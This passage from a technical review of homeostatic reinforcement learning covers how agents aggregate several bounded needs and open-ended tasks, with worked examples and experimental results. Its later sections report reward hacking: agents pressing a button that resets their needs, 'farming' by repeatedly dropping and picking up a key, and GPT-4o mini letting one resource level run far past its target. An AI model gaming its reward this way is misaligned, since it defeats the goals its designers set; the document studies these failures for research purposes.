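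Later research treats the two kinds of aversion separately. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, place multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks in separate classes and show that an ordinary single reward cannot express most tasks in either class. *AETDICE* describes a concave utility of average returns as a way to promote balance. It describes a utility of individual runs, which need not be concave, as a preference over what happens in each run. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) reports that single-objective learning methods often give biased results when the utility applies to individual runs.

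For needs with set points, a simple drive function produces both kinds of aversion. The sum of $e^{x_i}-1$ over all needs is zero when every need is at its set point and positive otherwise, so it can serve as a drive in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, with the fall in drive as the reward. The agent then minimises the average of the transformed deviations over time, and it avoids gambles that might leave a need far from its set point as well as plans that certainly would. Applying the curve at each step works here because its input is the current level of the need, whereas in the bottles experiment the inputs were the separate rewards for each step.

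### Newer methods for concave rules

Optimising a concave function of average returns creates a statistical problem that a linear sum does not. The agent has to weight its updates by the function's slope at each need's true average return, but it has only noisy estimates of that return. In MORE the weight is $e^{-V}$. If the estimate of $V$ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the computed weight is on average 1.65 times too large, and with standard deviation 2 it is 7.4 times too large. The agent therefore overweights the needs whose returns it estimates least reliably.

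Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that because of this bias, existing policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, need on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Their method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many samples instead of 10,000 times as many.

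The method estimates the weights from a random number of runs, usually a few and occasionally many. It scales up the difference between the large estimate and one from half as many runs, so that its estimates have about the same average as those from a large batch, with little extra computation. Ganesh and Aggarwal also prove that if the utility function is smooth enough, the largest part of the bias cancels without this technique. The exponential rule is smooth enough over any bounded range.

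Their main example is the α-fair utility, which engineers use to divide capacity in communication networks:

$$u_\alpha(x)=\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$, the logarithm takes its place. The inputs must be positive, so a designer would have to describe each need by its remaining reserve rather than its deviation. If every need has a limit 10 units from its set point, the reserves are (10, 10, 5) under Neglect, (9, 9, 6) under Middle and (7, 7, 7) under Even. Neglect is best at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, Middle at whole values from 2 to 7, and Even from 8 upwards. Like the exponential rule, this family runs from the plain sum to maximin, but multiplying all the reserves by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the designer sets the priority of the worst need through $\alpha$ rather than through the units.

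A broader line of work studies objectives that are concave functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists imitation, exploration, a penalised form of safety constraint and the linear sum as examples. Each average return is a linear function of these frequencies, so soft maximin applied to average returns is another example. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ganesh and Aggarwal show that the two formulations are equivalent.

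These methods still optimise averages. Other agents track past rewards in order to do well on each run. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that these agents, unlike ordinary ones, must keep receiving rewards, or an estimate of them, after training ends. This is easy for needs that the agent can sense, such as its temperature or battery charge. It is harder if one of the objectives is a person's approval, because someone then has to keep giving ratings.

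## Separate learners for each need: combining votes instead of rewards

A soft maximin agent learns a separate estimate for each objective but applies one formula to all of them. A modular agent gives each need its own learner with its own reward, and combines the learners' preferences only when it has to act. The designer then needs a rule for settling disagreements between learners.

### One network or four

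*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two designs on a grid with four resources. The resources are centred on the corners of a square with sides of ten steps, and each thins out within a few steps of its centre. The agent sees only the nine cells around it, so it can detect almost nothing from the middle of the grid, where it starts. It has four internal levels, each of which starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 per step and has a set point of 5. The agent raises a level by standing where the matching resource is plentiful. The resources never run out, but the agent has only one run of 30,000 steps to learn in.

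The single agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Its reward is the fall in the Keramati–Gutkin drive, with $n=4$ and $m=2$. The modular agent has four smaller networks. Each receives the same inputs as the single network, including all four levels, but its reward is the fall in the drive from one need. The agent adds up the four networks' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Both agents have about 1.09 million parameters and use a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it worked best for the single network.

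Deep Q-networks usually start by acting at random and become less random over time. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with longer phases. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with a phase of one step, after which only 1% of its moves were random. They attribute this to the learners making each other explore. When the food learner has the strongest preference, the agent goes to the food, and the water learner gains experience of a place it would not have chosen.

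The modular agent also settled near its set points sooner, whereas the single network first overshot them. Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. Averaged over 50 agents of each kind, the single network's other three levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent's stayed steady.

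The group's longer paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped well with changing environments and growing numbers of competing needs, and attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient representations. The number of combinations of internal levels grows exponentially with the number of needs. With ten levels per need, for example, two needs give 100 combinations and six give a million. A learner that only regulates water can ignore most of these combinations, although in the 2022 design it receives the levels of all the needs and has to learn which ones don't matter.

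Other researchers studying homeostatic agents have used only one learner. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses one for a two-resource problem because its aim is to imitate a single autonomous animal.

### The rule changed along with the architecture

Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the same exponents, but their aggregation rules still differed. With these exponents, the drive from a single need is the square of its deviation, so the four modules' rewards add up to the fall in $\sum_i x_i^2$. The modules together therefore minimise this sum, while the single network minimises $\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^4}$. In the three-plan example, Middle is best under the modules' rule and Even is best under the single network's.

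The difference matters most in the experiment with the fixed level. A level of 20 is 15 units from its set point, which adds 50,625 under the root. The table shows the reward for moving one other need one unit closer to its set point, with the remaining two at theirs.

| Deviation of the need | Its own learner | Single network, fourth need satisfied | Single network, fourth level fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
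| From 2 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.033 |
| From 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed level yields no reward because it never changes. But it also shrinks the single network's rewards for the other needs through the shared root, by a factor of 90 in the first row and 450 in the second. A network with perfect estimates would still regulate the other three needs, since tiny rewards can be ranked as well as large ones, but ordinary estimation errors make good moves hard to distinguish from bad ones. The unfamiliar input may also have hurt performance, although the four modules received the same input and kept working.

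The same effect could make a single network look worse as needs are added. If $N$ needs are each $x$ away from their set points, a small improvement in one of them gives the single network a reward of $2x/\sqrt N$ per unit and gives that need's own learner $2x$. Going from four needs to sixteen therefore halves the single network's reward for the same improvement, whatever its architecture.

The score also slightly favours the modules' rule, because Dulberg and colleagues measured performance by the plain sum of deviations over the last 15,000 steps, and Middle beats Even on that sum. This probably made little difference in a grid where an agent can keep all four levels near 5. The exploration result is also harder to explain by the change of rule, because all four needs are equally far off at the start and the two rewards then differ only by a factor of two. To separate the two causes, a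 researcher could train a single network on the fall in summed squares and compare it with the same four modules.

### What each learner assumes about the future

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already proposed adding up the learners' values and found a problem with it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best action will follow. Each learner therefore assumes that it alone will control the agent from the next step onwards. The water learner, for example, assumes that the agent will next do what is best for water, but the agent may go and eat.

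Suppose an agent can spend the day in one of two valleys. In the first, food and water are at opposite ends, and the agent has time to reach only one of them, for 3 units. In the second, it can get 2 units of each. The food learner values the first valley at 3, because it expects to go to the food, and the water learner also values it at 3. Their total is 6, against 4 for the second valley, so the agent chooses the first and gets 3. In general,

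$$\sum_i \max_a Q_i(a)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_i Q_i(a)$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is learner $i$'s value for action $a$. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every learner, so the estimates are most inflated where the needs conflict.

The agent can even stop acting. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a state with two goals, where reaching either one ends the run and the agent can also wait. Each learner's value for waiting assumes that the agent will reach that learner's goal on the next step, so the values add up to $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$. With rewards of 1 and 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, waiting scores 2.25 and the better goal scores 1.5. The scores are the same on every step, so the agent keeps waiting. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and drink, but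 here the two options don't have to be equally good.

They prove that this cannot happen if no action is ever worse for any learner than losing a turn. Moving around breaks this condition, because a step towards the water is often a step away from the food.

Dulberg and colleagues' modules use Q-learning, so their values have this bias. The bias probably did little harm in their experiment, because a meal did not end the run and the discount factor was 0.5, which gives all future steps together the same weight as the present one. A factor of 0.99 would give them 99 times the weight of the present step.

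Russell and Zimdars fix this by training each learner with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent goes to the food in the first valley, the water learner's value for that valley falls to 0. The total becomes 3, so the agent chooses the second valley. They show that this training leads to the best overall policy. Laroche and colleagues also consider having every learner assume that future actions are random. This makes the learners consistent and prevents the endless waiting, but the agent plans poorly over long periods.

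In a simplified version of the game Ms. Pac-Man, Laroche and colleagues found that the biased method became very unstable when they added noise. Learners that used the agent's real next action scored about as well without noise and were robust when it was added. But such learners may fail to converge if each sees only part of the state, because the agent's choices then depend on things that some of them can't observe.

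Laroche and colleagues prove that if every learner sees the whole state, the learners' updates add up to exactly the Q-learning update of a single learner with the summed reward. In a problem small enough for a table of values, four repaired modules with squared drives therefore learn the same behaviour as one learner rewarded for the fall in summed squares. Which needs the agent sacrifices then depends on the curve applied to each need, not on whether the learner is split. With neural networks, the split can still affect how quickly and reliably the agent learns.

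Separate values can also explain an agent's choices, as with the robot that smashed a vase. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use them in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to find the smallest set of reasons that explains why an agent preferred one action to another.

### Choosing which learner decides

Adding up values requires them to be on comparable scales. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) tested this with a simulated rabbit that has one learner for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. On a grid of 25 squares, a single learner for both needs must handle 15,625 combinations of rabbit, food and wolf positions, while each separate learner must handle only 625. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the agent that added up values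 settled at a clearly lower score.

Arbi-Q instead adds a learner, the arbitrator, that chooses which module acts. Because the arbitrator ignores the size of the modules' values, the rescaling did not affect it. But it needs its own reward, which in the experiment was 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The designer has to write the trade-off between needs into this reward, so the aggregation problem has moved to the arbitrator.

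Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, based on Arrow's theorem about elections, that no voting rule for three or more actions can have every property a designer might want. These properties include following unanimous preferences, ignoring the scale of each learner's values and not letting one learner always decide. For a homeostatic agent, ignoring scale is the easiest property to give up, because the designer can make the scales comparable by dividing each deviation by its tolerance.

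Designers can also blend the learners' preferred actions. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) merges the outputs of several learning processes in a "council", which requires actions to be vectors. Learning with vectors worked better than learning to choose among ready-made collision-avoidance routines, which the council could not merge. Averaging vectors can fail when needs conflict, since an agent pulled equally towards food on the left and water on the right would stand still.

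The simplest way to avoid blending is to obey the need with the largest deviation, as the robot does in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), which has thirst, hunger and curiosity. This ignores how much the agent can do about the need at the moment. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, proposed W-learning, in which the learner that would lose most by being overruled gets control. Each learner $i$ has a weight $W_i$ for every state, and the highest weight wins. The losers then move their weights towards

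$$Q_i(a_i)-\big(r_i+\gamma\max_b Q_i'(b)\big)$$

Here $Q_i(a_i)$ is what the learner expected from its own preferred action $a_i$. The bracketed term is what it got from the winner's action, made up of the reward $r_i$ and the value of the best action $b$ in the next state. If no action can improve a need, its learner loses nothing by being overruled, so it never takes control. This avoids the problem that a maximin agent has with such needs.

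Humphrys also tested a simpler rule in which the learner with the highest value for its preferred action wins. Suppose one learner values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. Under the simpler rule, the agent takes the first action, whose values sum to 1.1. Under W-learning, it takes the second action, whose values sum to 1.9, because the second learner would lose 0.9 if overruled and the first would lose only 0.1.

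He compared the rules on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, recharge, put out fires, watch strangers and keep out of the family's way.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single network | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.612 |
| W-learning | 13.446 |
| Learned switch between modules | 13.641 |
| Highest value wins | **15.313** |

W-learning did worse than the simpler rule. Humphrys suggests that cases like the two-action example were rare, because when a detour made little difference to one learner, going without it usually made little difference to the other. The comparison with the single network is also uneven, since a genetic algorithm tuned the size of each module's rewards for the last two rules that had no switch. In his later thesis chapter, *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, Humphrys still expects the approach behind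 W-learning to be better in general.

### Bidding for control

In Shabadi and Mallik (2026), *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, the learners bid for control. The highest bidder chooses the agent's actions for a fixed number of steps, which stops control from switching between learners too often. Every bid carries a penalty, so a learner benefits from bidding high only when it has a lot to gain from control. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the penalty, all the learners overbid and performance fell.

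A learner's bid depends on its gain from control, the difference between its expected return if it wins the next round and if it loses. Shabadi and Mallik prove that when at least three learners bid and all of them pay, the one with the largest gain $G_1$ wins with probability $1-G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_2$ is the second-largest gain. The result assumes that the three largest gains differ and that every learner bids as well as it can given the others' bids. If the two largest gains are 10 and 8, the learner with the largest gain wins 60% of the time, and if they are 10 and 2, it wins 90% of the time.

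Their main test has a robot deliver food to eight cats on a 30 by 30 grid before they wander off. The score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The auction in which everyone pays averaged 72.5, and the one in which only the winner pays averaged 49.4. A neural-network version of W-learning averaged −10.3, and the best single network averaged −14.2. Shabadi and Mallik attribute W-learning's result to the learners' similar values, which made the loss from being overruled too small to separate them.

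The single networks trained on the total reward across all the cats, so these results are better evidence for the modular architecture than those of Dulberg and colleagues, where the aggregation rule also differed. However, the hints that guided each agent towards the cats differed, and the advantage was much smaller in the Atari game Air-raid, where the best auction scored 3,903 and the single network 3,549.

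### Needs that are always outvoted

Suppose food, water and salt are each 2 units from their set points and all lie to the left, while warmth lies to the right. Both trips take the same time, and each brings the needs it serves one unit closer to their set points. With squared drives, going left is worth 3 to each of the food, water and salt learners. If warmth is $x$ units from its set point, going right is worth $2x-1$ to the warmth learner. The table shows how cold the agent has to be before it goes right.

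| Rule | Goes to warmth once its deviation exceeds |
|---|---|
| Sum of the four learners' values | 5 |
| Dulberg's single network ($n=4$, $m=2$) | 2.7 |
| Learner with the most to gain decides | 2 |

The modular agent that adds up values takes longest to serve the outvoted need, warmth. It eventually does so only because the value of relief grows with the deviation. If each learner's drive were simply the deviation, going left would always be worth 3 in total and going right 1, so the agent would never go to warmth, however cold it became.

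Giving control to the learner with the most to gain protects warmth, but the majority loses more than warmth gains. At a warmth deviation of 2.1, the agent goes right for a gain of 3.2 and gives up a combined gain of 9. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this limitation with an example in which the robot may serve one urgent cat in a far corner while several slightly less urgent ones wait together in the opposite corner. They suggest that learners with a common interest could combine their urgency.

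With an arbitrator like Arbi-Q, the outcome depends on the arbitrator's reward. If the arbitrator earns a point for every step the agent survives, its reward doesn't favor seeking warmth until the cold threatens survival, so the agent may stay uncomfortably cold for its whole life.

A need can also be neglected because its learner never finds the resource. The learners in a modular agent explore by following each other's preferences, which may never lead to a resource that is far from everything the others seek. The learner's values for all the moves then stay about equal, so it doesn't affect which move is chosen, however large its deviation becomes. Some random exploration is still useful for such a need, even if the other learners can do without it.

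## Bounded needs beside an open-ended task

An agent that has only needs can rest once it has met them all. Most useful agents also have a task, such as delivering parcels or collecting gold, and the task is often open-ended, meaning that more is always better. Because the agent can still improve on the task after every need has reached its set point, the aggregation rule determines how far it lets its needs slip to get more work done.

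### How far a task pushes a need off its set point

Suppose a robot gets more work done the longer it puts off recharging. Each unit of charge below the set point brings extra work worth $w$, and a deviation of $d$ units carries a penalty of $kd^2$. The robot minimises

$$k\,d^2-w\,d$$

The slope of this expression is $2kd-w$, which is zero at

$$d=\frac{w}{2k}$$

The robot therefore settles at this deviation instead of its set point. With $k=1$ and $w=4$ it stays 2 units short of charge, where the extra work is worth 8 and the penalty is 4. It does not return to the set point because, at any smaller deviation, a little more work gains more than the added deviation loses. The bonus for palatable food in Keramati and Gutkin's model raises the set point in the same way.

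A larger $k$ shrinks the displacement but never removes it, because the squared penalty is flat at zero. The first small deviation therefore adds almost no penalty, while the first unit of work earns the full $w$. With a linear penalty $kd$, which has no flat part, the robot stays exactly at its set point while $w$ is below $k$ and lets its charge fall without limit once $w$ is above $k$.

Designers can limit the displacement by making the penalty steeper. With a penalty of $kd^4$, the robot rests at $d=(w/4k)^{1/3}$, which grows slowly as the task becomes more valuable. They can also give the task diminishing returns. If the extra work is worth $w\ln(1+d)$, the next unit is worth $w/(1+d)$, and with a penalty of $kd^2$ the robot stops where $2kd(1+d)=w$.

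A tolerance range makes the deviation larger because, as with the heated room, the robot uses the whole range and then goes past its edge, here by the same $w/(2k)$ as before. If the need has strict priority, the robot works until the need reaches the edge of its range and then stops, however valuable the task is. The table gives the resting deviation for $k=1$, using a tolerance range of one unit for the rules that include a range.

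| Rule | $w=1$ | $w=10$ | $w=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, constant bonus | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Fourth power, constant bonus | 0.63 | 1.36 | 2.92 |
| Square, logarithmic bonus | 0.37 | 1.79 | 6.59 |
| Square beyond a tolerance range, constant bonus | 1.5 | 6 | 51 |
| Strict priority with a tolerance range | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Strict priority gives the strongest guarantee, but $w$ then has no effect, so the designer can no longer use it to tell the robot that today's delivery is urgent. Without a tolerance range, a robot would never start work if every job drained its battery a little.

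The logarithm works better when the agent applies it to its total output so far rather than to each step's output. Suppose $w=10$ and an agent that looks one step ahead produces $d$ units of output at each step, where $d$ is its deviation from the set point. It starts 1.79 units off. After 100 steps it has produced about 30 units, so another unit adds little, and the deviation has fallen to about 0.16. An agent that planned all 100 steps in advance would stay about 0.22 off throughout. Both agents need an accurate record of their total output and of how far their needs have slipped. SFELLA's agent kept collecting gold and neglected food and drink because its record of the losses faded.

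A logarithmic barrier can enforce a limit without a strict ranking. If $L$ is the limit, the designer adds a penalty of $-c\ln(L-d)$, which grows without bound as the deviation $d$ approaches $L$. The robot then rests at $L-c/w$, or at its set point if $L-c/w$ is negative. With $L=10$ and $c=10$, it rests at 0, 9 and 9.9 for the three values of $w$ in the table. It never plans to cross the limit, but at $w=100$ a random disturbance of 0.1 is enough to push it over. *AETDICE* tested a similar barrier on a simulated walking robot, which collapsed when it optimised efficiency alone but not when the barrier was added.

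### Rewards for relief weaken the needs

These results assume that the robot pays a penalty for its deviation at every step. Under the Keramati–Gutkin reward it earns the fall in drive instead, and by the equivalence proof the discounted total then contains only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of each step's drive. While the drive is the only source of reward, this fraction does no harm, because it scales every plan's penalty alike. Beside a task it does, because the task's reward keeps its full size. The robot now minimises $(1-\gamma)kd^2-wd$ and rests at

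$$d=\frac{w}{2k(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the displacement is 100 times as large as under the per-step penalty. For $k=1$ and $w=0.1$, the robot rests 5 units from its set point instead of 0.05.

Dividing the reward for relief by $1-\gamma$ restores the full penalty, and the agent still gains nothing on its needs by dying early in a bad state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the relief rewards become 100 times larger, so a designer may have to rescale all the rewards to keep training stable. Without this correction, a designer who adds a task reward to a working homeostatic agent can easily conclude that the agent has stopped responding to its needs, when their effective weight was always a hundredth of what it appeared to be.

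### Squares for needs, diminishing returns for tasks

SEBA, one of the soft maximin rules that Smith and colleagues tested, squares alignment objectives and leaves performance linear, so it is the formula above with $k=w=1$. An agent accepts a violation of size $a$ whenever the task gains more than $a^2$. For a gain of 10, it would accept a violation of 3 but not one of 3.2. One of Smith and colleagues' illustrations shows such a trade, in a state where performance improves a lot, alignment slips slightly and the total goes up.

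The linear task term counts a gain of 10 the same whether the agent's task total is high or negative, so the designer doesn't have to choose a zero point. But a large enough task gain outweighs any violation of a bounded need.

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, gives the task a curve as well. Roland Pihlakas is an independent researcher who worked on SEBA with Smith. He compares safety objectives to the constraints in an optimisation problem, such as a limit on a lorry's load, except that they are soft. The agent can trade them off a little, and their weight rises steeply as the deviation grows. In his proposal each need contributes a weighted squared deviation, and each open-ended objective contributes a curve with diminishing returns, typically a logarithm. With needs $x_i$ and task totals $y_j$, the agent maximises something like

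$$-\sum_i k_i x_i^2+\sum_j w_j\ln(1+y_j)$$

He thinks a strict ranking with needs on top is probably unnecessary, because the squared penalties usually outweigh the coin bonus anyway. With all weights at 1, a logarithmic bonus for a million coins is $\ln(1{,}000{,}001)$, or 13.8, which equals the penalty for a single need at a deviation of 3.7. In the three-plan example, the squares sum to 25 for Neglect and 18 for Middle, so the coins from choosing Neglect would have to be worth more than 7 to make it the better plan. That takes 8 coins with a linear bonus and about 1,100 with a logarithmic one.

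The protection depends heavily on the weight, though. If the designer doubles the weight on coins, the logarithm only has to reach 3.5, and 33 coins are enough to make the agent choose Neglect. A weight that is wrong by a factor of two therefore changes the number of coins needed by a factor of more than 30. Needs that must never cross a limit still require a firmer safeguard. Pihlakas suggests treating some safety objectives as hard constraints relative to the task while still trading them off against each other.

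The logarithm also favors balanced progress across several tasks. Five gold coins and five silver ones score 3.58, while ten gold coins and no silver score 2.40, although the two would tie under a linear sum.

Pihlakas's main caveat concerns tasks whose total can fall below zero, such as money when the agent is in debt. To keep balancing its objectives, the agent needs a curve that stays concave below zero, and the common choice is an exponential, as in SFELLA. A debt of 10 then scores $1-e^{10}$, about −22,000. If the penalty on a need is the square of its deviation, the agent would accept a deviation of 148 to avoid that debt, even if it starved as a result. He warns that task losses can dominate the needs in this way and cause runaway behaviour.

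A designer could continue the logarithm below zero with a gentler curve. The function $y-y^2/2$ has the same value, slope and curvature as $\ln(1+y)$ at zero and stays concave. A debt of 10 would score −60, about as bad as a deviation of 7.7. Debts and needs would grow worse at comparable rates, so neither would dominate the other merely because of the curve's shape.

### Tests that mix needs with a task

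Pihlakas built a set of small gridworlds to test these ideas, two of which combine bounded needs with open-ended objectives. In both, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 400 steps. It observes its food and water levels and loses points whenever either is too low or too high. It also gains points, with no upper limit, for collecting gold in one test and gold and silver in the other.

Standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each test, with 100 training runs for each of nine configurations. The language model GPT-4o mini learned only from its message history, in a single run. A hand-written program gave an estimate of the best achievable score.

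| Agent | Food, drink and gold | Food, drink, gold and silver |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | **16.73** | **16.82** |
| GPT-4o mini | −169.05 | −167.60 |
| Best trained agent | −174.82 | −173.47 |
| Random moves | −177.25 | −176.47 |
| Worst trained agent | −183.50 | −183.42 |

In both tests, eight of the nine trained configurations scored worse than random moves on maps whose layout changed between episodes. Keeping the layout the same helped only modestly, with best scores of −164.60 and −166.37.

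The hand-written program did well, so the tests are solvable. The trained agents scored between −182 and −185 even when the map had food and drink but no gold. They had therefore not learned to regulate their needs, and the gold probably wasn't why they failed. These results are evidence that standard algorithms struggle with regulation, but they are little evidence of how a trained agent would trade off a need against a task. GPT-4o mini's score also reflects its memory, because its message history outgrew the available space in both mixed tests and the oldest messages were dropped.

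Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models on a simpler version without a map. At each of 100 steps, the model chooses how much of a resource to consume. The level then changes by that amount plus a random fluctuation, and the model should keep it near a target of 100. The model earns a reward proportional to the amount it consumes and loses points when the level is more than 10 units from the target. The open-ended reward and the need with a tolerance range therefore both depend on the same resource.

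Two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, both models sometimes let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both levels for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource, whose level ended 227 units above its target. In another run, it raised its consumption by 5 units at nearly every step until it was taking 325 at a time, and the second level finished 10,978 units above its target, while the first finished only 3 above.

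The displacement formula doesn't explain this. An agent that traded consumption against deviation at a fixed rate would push both levels off target by about the same amount, since they had the same target and did not affect each other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other possible causes, including that the models imitate their own recent actions and that training on linear sums of rewards has taught them to pursue one objective at a time. They also ask whether the failures would persist if the models saw only the levels and no rewards. Testing this would show how much the open-ended reward contributes. Their paper presents selected failures without overall rates, but readers could calculate how common the runaway is from the raw logs, which are public. Newer models may behave differently.

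### A capped reward and a reset button

An agent can't collect more relief than the drive it started with, so exploiting a reward for relief should never gain it much. This is one reason to expect such a reward to be safe beside a task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid games. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. It earns up to 1 point for solving the puzzle, and slightly less the longer it takes. Unlike gold, the task is rewarded only once per run, but it has no set point and is part of the same reward as the needs.

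The agent has three needs, each with a level between 0 and 1 and a set point of 0. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object resets the need to grasp to 0, and operating a door resets the need to open to 0. All three levels start at 0.5 and rise slightly at every step. The drive is the sum of the squared levels, so it starts at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$, and the reward is the fall in drive.

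No policy can earn more than 0.75 from relief in a run, by the same algebra as in the equivalence proof. An agent can't earn more by letting a need rise and relieving it again, because relief only regains the reward lost during the rise. For example, the agent loses 0.25 when the level rises from 0 to 0.5, and regains only that 0.25 through relief.

Metoyer then gave the agent a shortcut. One of its seven actions normally does nothing, and in some of the experiments this action set all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of a run earns the full 0.75 immediately.

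Even with this button, an agent earns more reward by solving the puzzle. An agent that doesn't solve it earns at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer searched for good solutions on 200 layouts of each puzzle. In the settings with a button, the best solutions earned a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout and pressed the button only once or twice. The best policy is therefore to reset the needs, then solve the puzzle.

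The agents did not learn this policy in two million steps of training with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts an agent's policy directly. The table gives the number of training runs that ended with a reliable solution. Normalisation means that PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action was within each batch of experience. Growth is how much each need rises per step.

| Puzzle | Growth | Normalisation | With the button | Without it |
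|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, 2 of 80 runs solved DoorKey with the button and 71 of 80 without it.

### Why a small reward can stop learning

The agents with the button chose almost at random throughout training. They pressed it on 6 to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a random agent. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in most runs but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96% of the available relief.

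Part of the explanation is that pressing the button shrinks the rewards that lead the agent towards the goal. Without the button, picking up the key lowers the grasping need from about 0.5 to 0 and earns a reward of about 0.25, and opening the door earns a similar reward. With occasional presses, all three needs stay around 0.1, so picking up the key earns only about 0.01. Metoyer also trained agents whose needs never refilled, and they learned about as fast as the others, which suggests that the rewards for each stage were what helped.

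Losing the hints can't be the whole explanation, because agents that received only the task reward did better than agents with the button. With normalisation on, they solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with the button. In KeyCorridor they solved all 20 runs without the hints, while agents with the button solved none.

Metoyer hypothesises that a nearly random agent has little left to gain from relief, yet learns mostly from it. Pressing at random about 91 times in a full run keeps the needs low and would probably earn most of the 0.75. Each press gives a small, immediate reward, whereas the agent rarely reaches the goal. The learner then mostly adjusts when it presses, and normalisation scales the rare goal reward relative to all the small rewards for pressing.

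Some of the evidence fits. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, so they had the chance to learn from it. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to solve the puzzle regularly. Most agents therefore never learned the task, rather than learning it and then abandoning it for the button. The role of normalisation remains unclear, because without normalisation the agents with the button still failed, but so did agents with only the task reward. Metoyer also used a single setting for how strongly PPO encourages random exploration, which may matter a great deal for policies that stay almost random.

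The cap limits how much an ideal agent could gain by abandoning the task, but not how often the reward arrives or how much of the learner's experience it takes up. The best policy behaves well in the 200 layouts, but a designer who checks only this can still train an agent that never finds that policy.

### Putting a price on relief

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every press. The table covers DoorKey with growth of 1/160 and normalisation on. Its last two columns describe typical runs near the end of training.

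| Price per press | Training runs that solved the puzzle | Presses per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 22 |

At a penalty of 0.01 per press, 27 presses lose 0.27, still less than the 0.75 that relief can earn. At 0.1, an agent that pressed at random for a whole run would lose about 9 points. That is clearly worse than doing nothing, so the learner has a strong incentive to stop. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too low and that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed.

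On a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing the button at a penalty of about 0.011 per press. The penalty that worked was 0.1, roughly nine times as high, though Metoyer tested nothing in between. A designer who calculated the penalty from the best policy alone might set it too low for a learning agent. Even at 0.1, the agents learned more slowly than agents without a button. The method also depends on detecting every press, which is simple in a grid game but harder when an agent has found its own way to interfere with a sensor.

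### Relieving one need while the others saturate

The needs also caused problems in some experiments without a button. When they grew quickly, some DoorKey agents learned to keep dropping the key and picking it up until the run ended, which Metoyer calls farming. No agent did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

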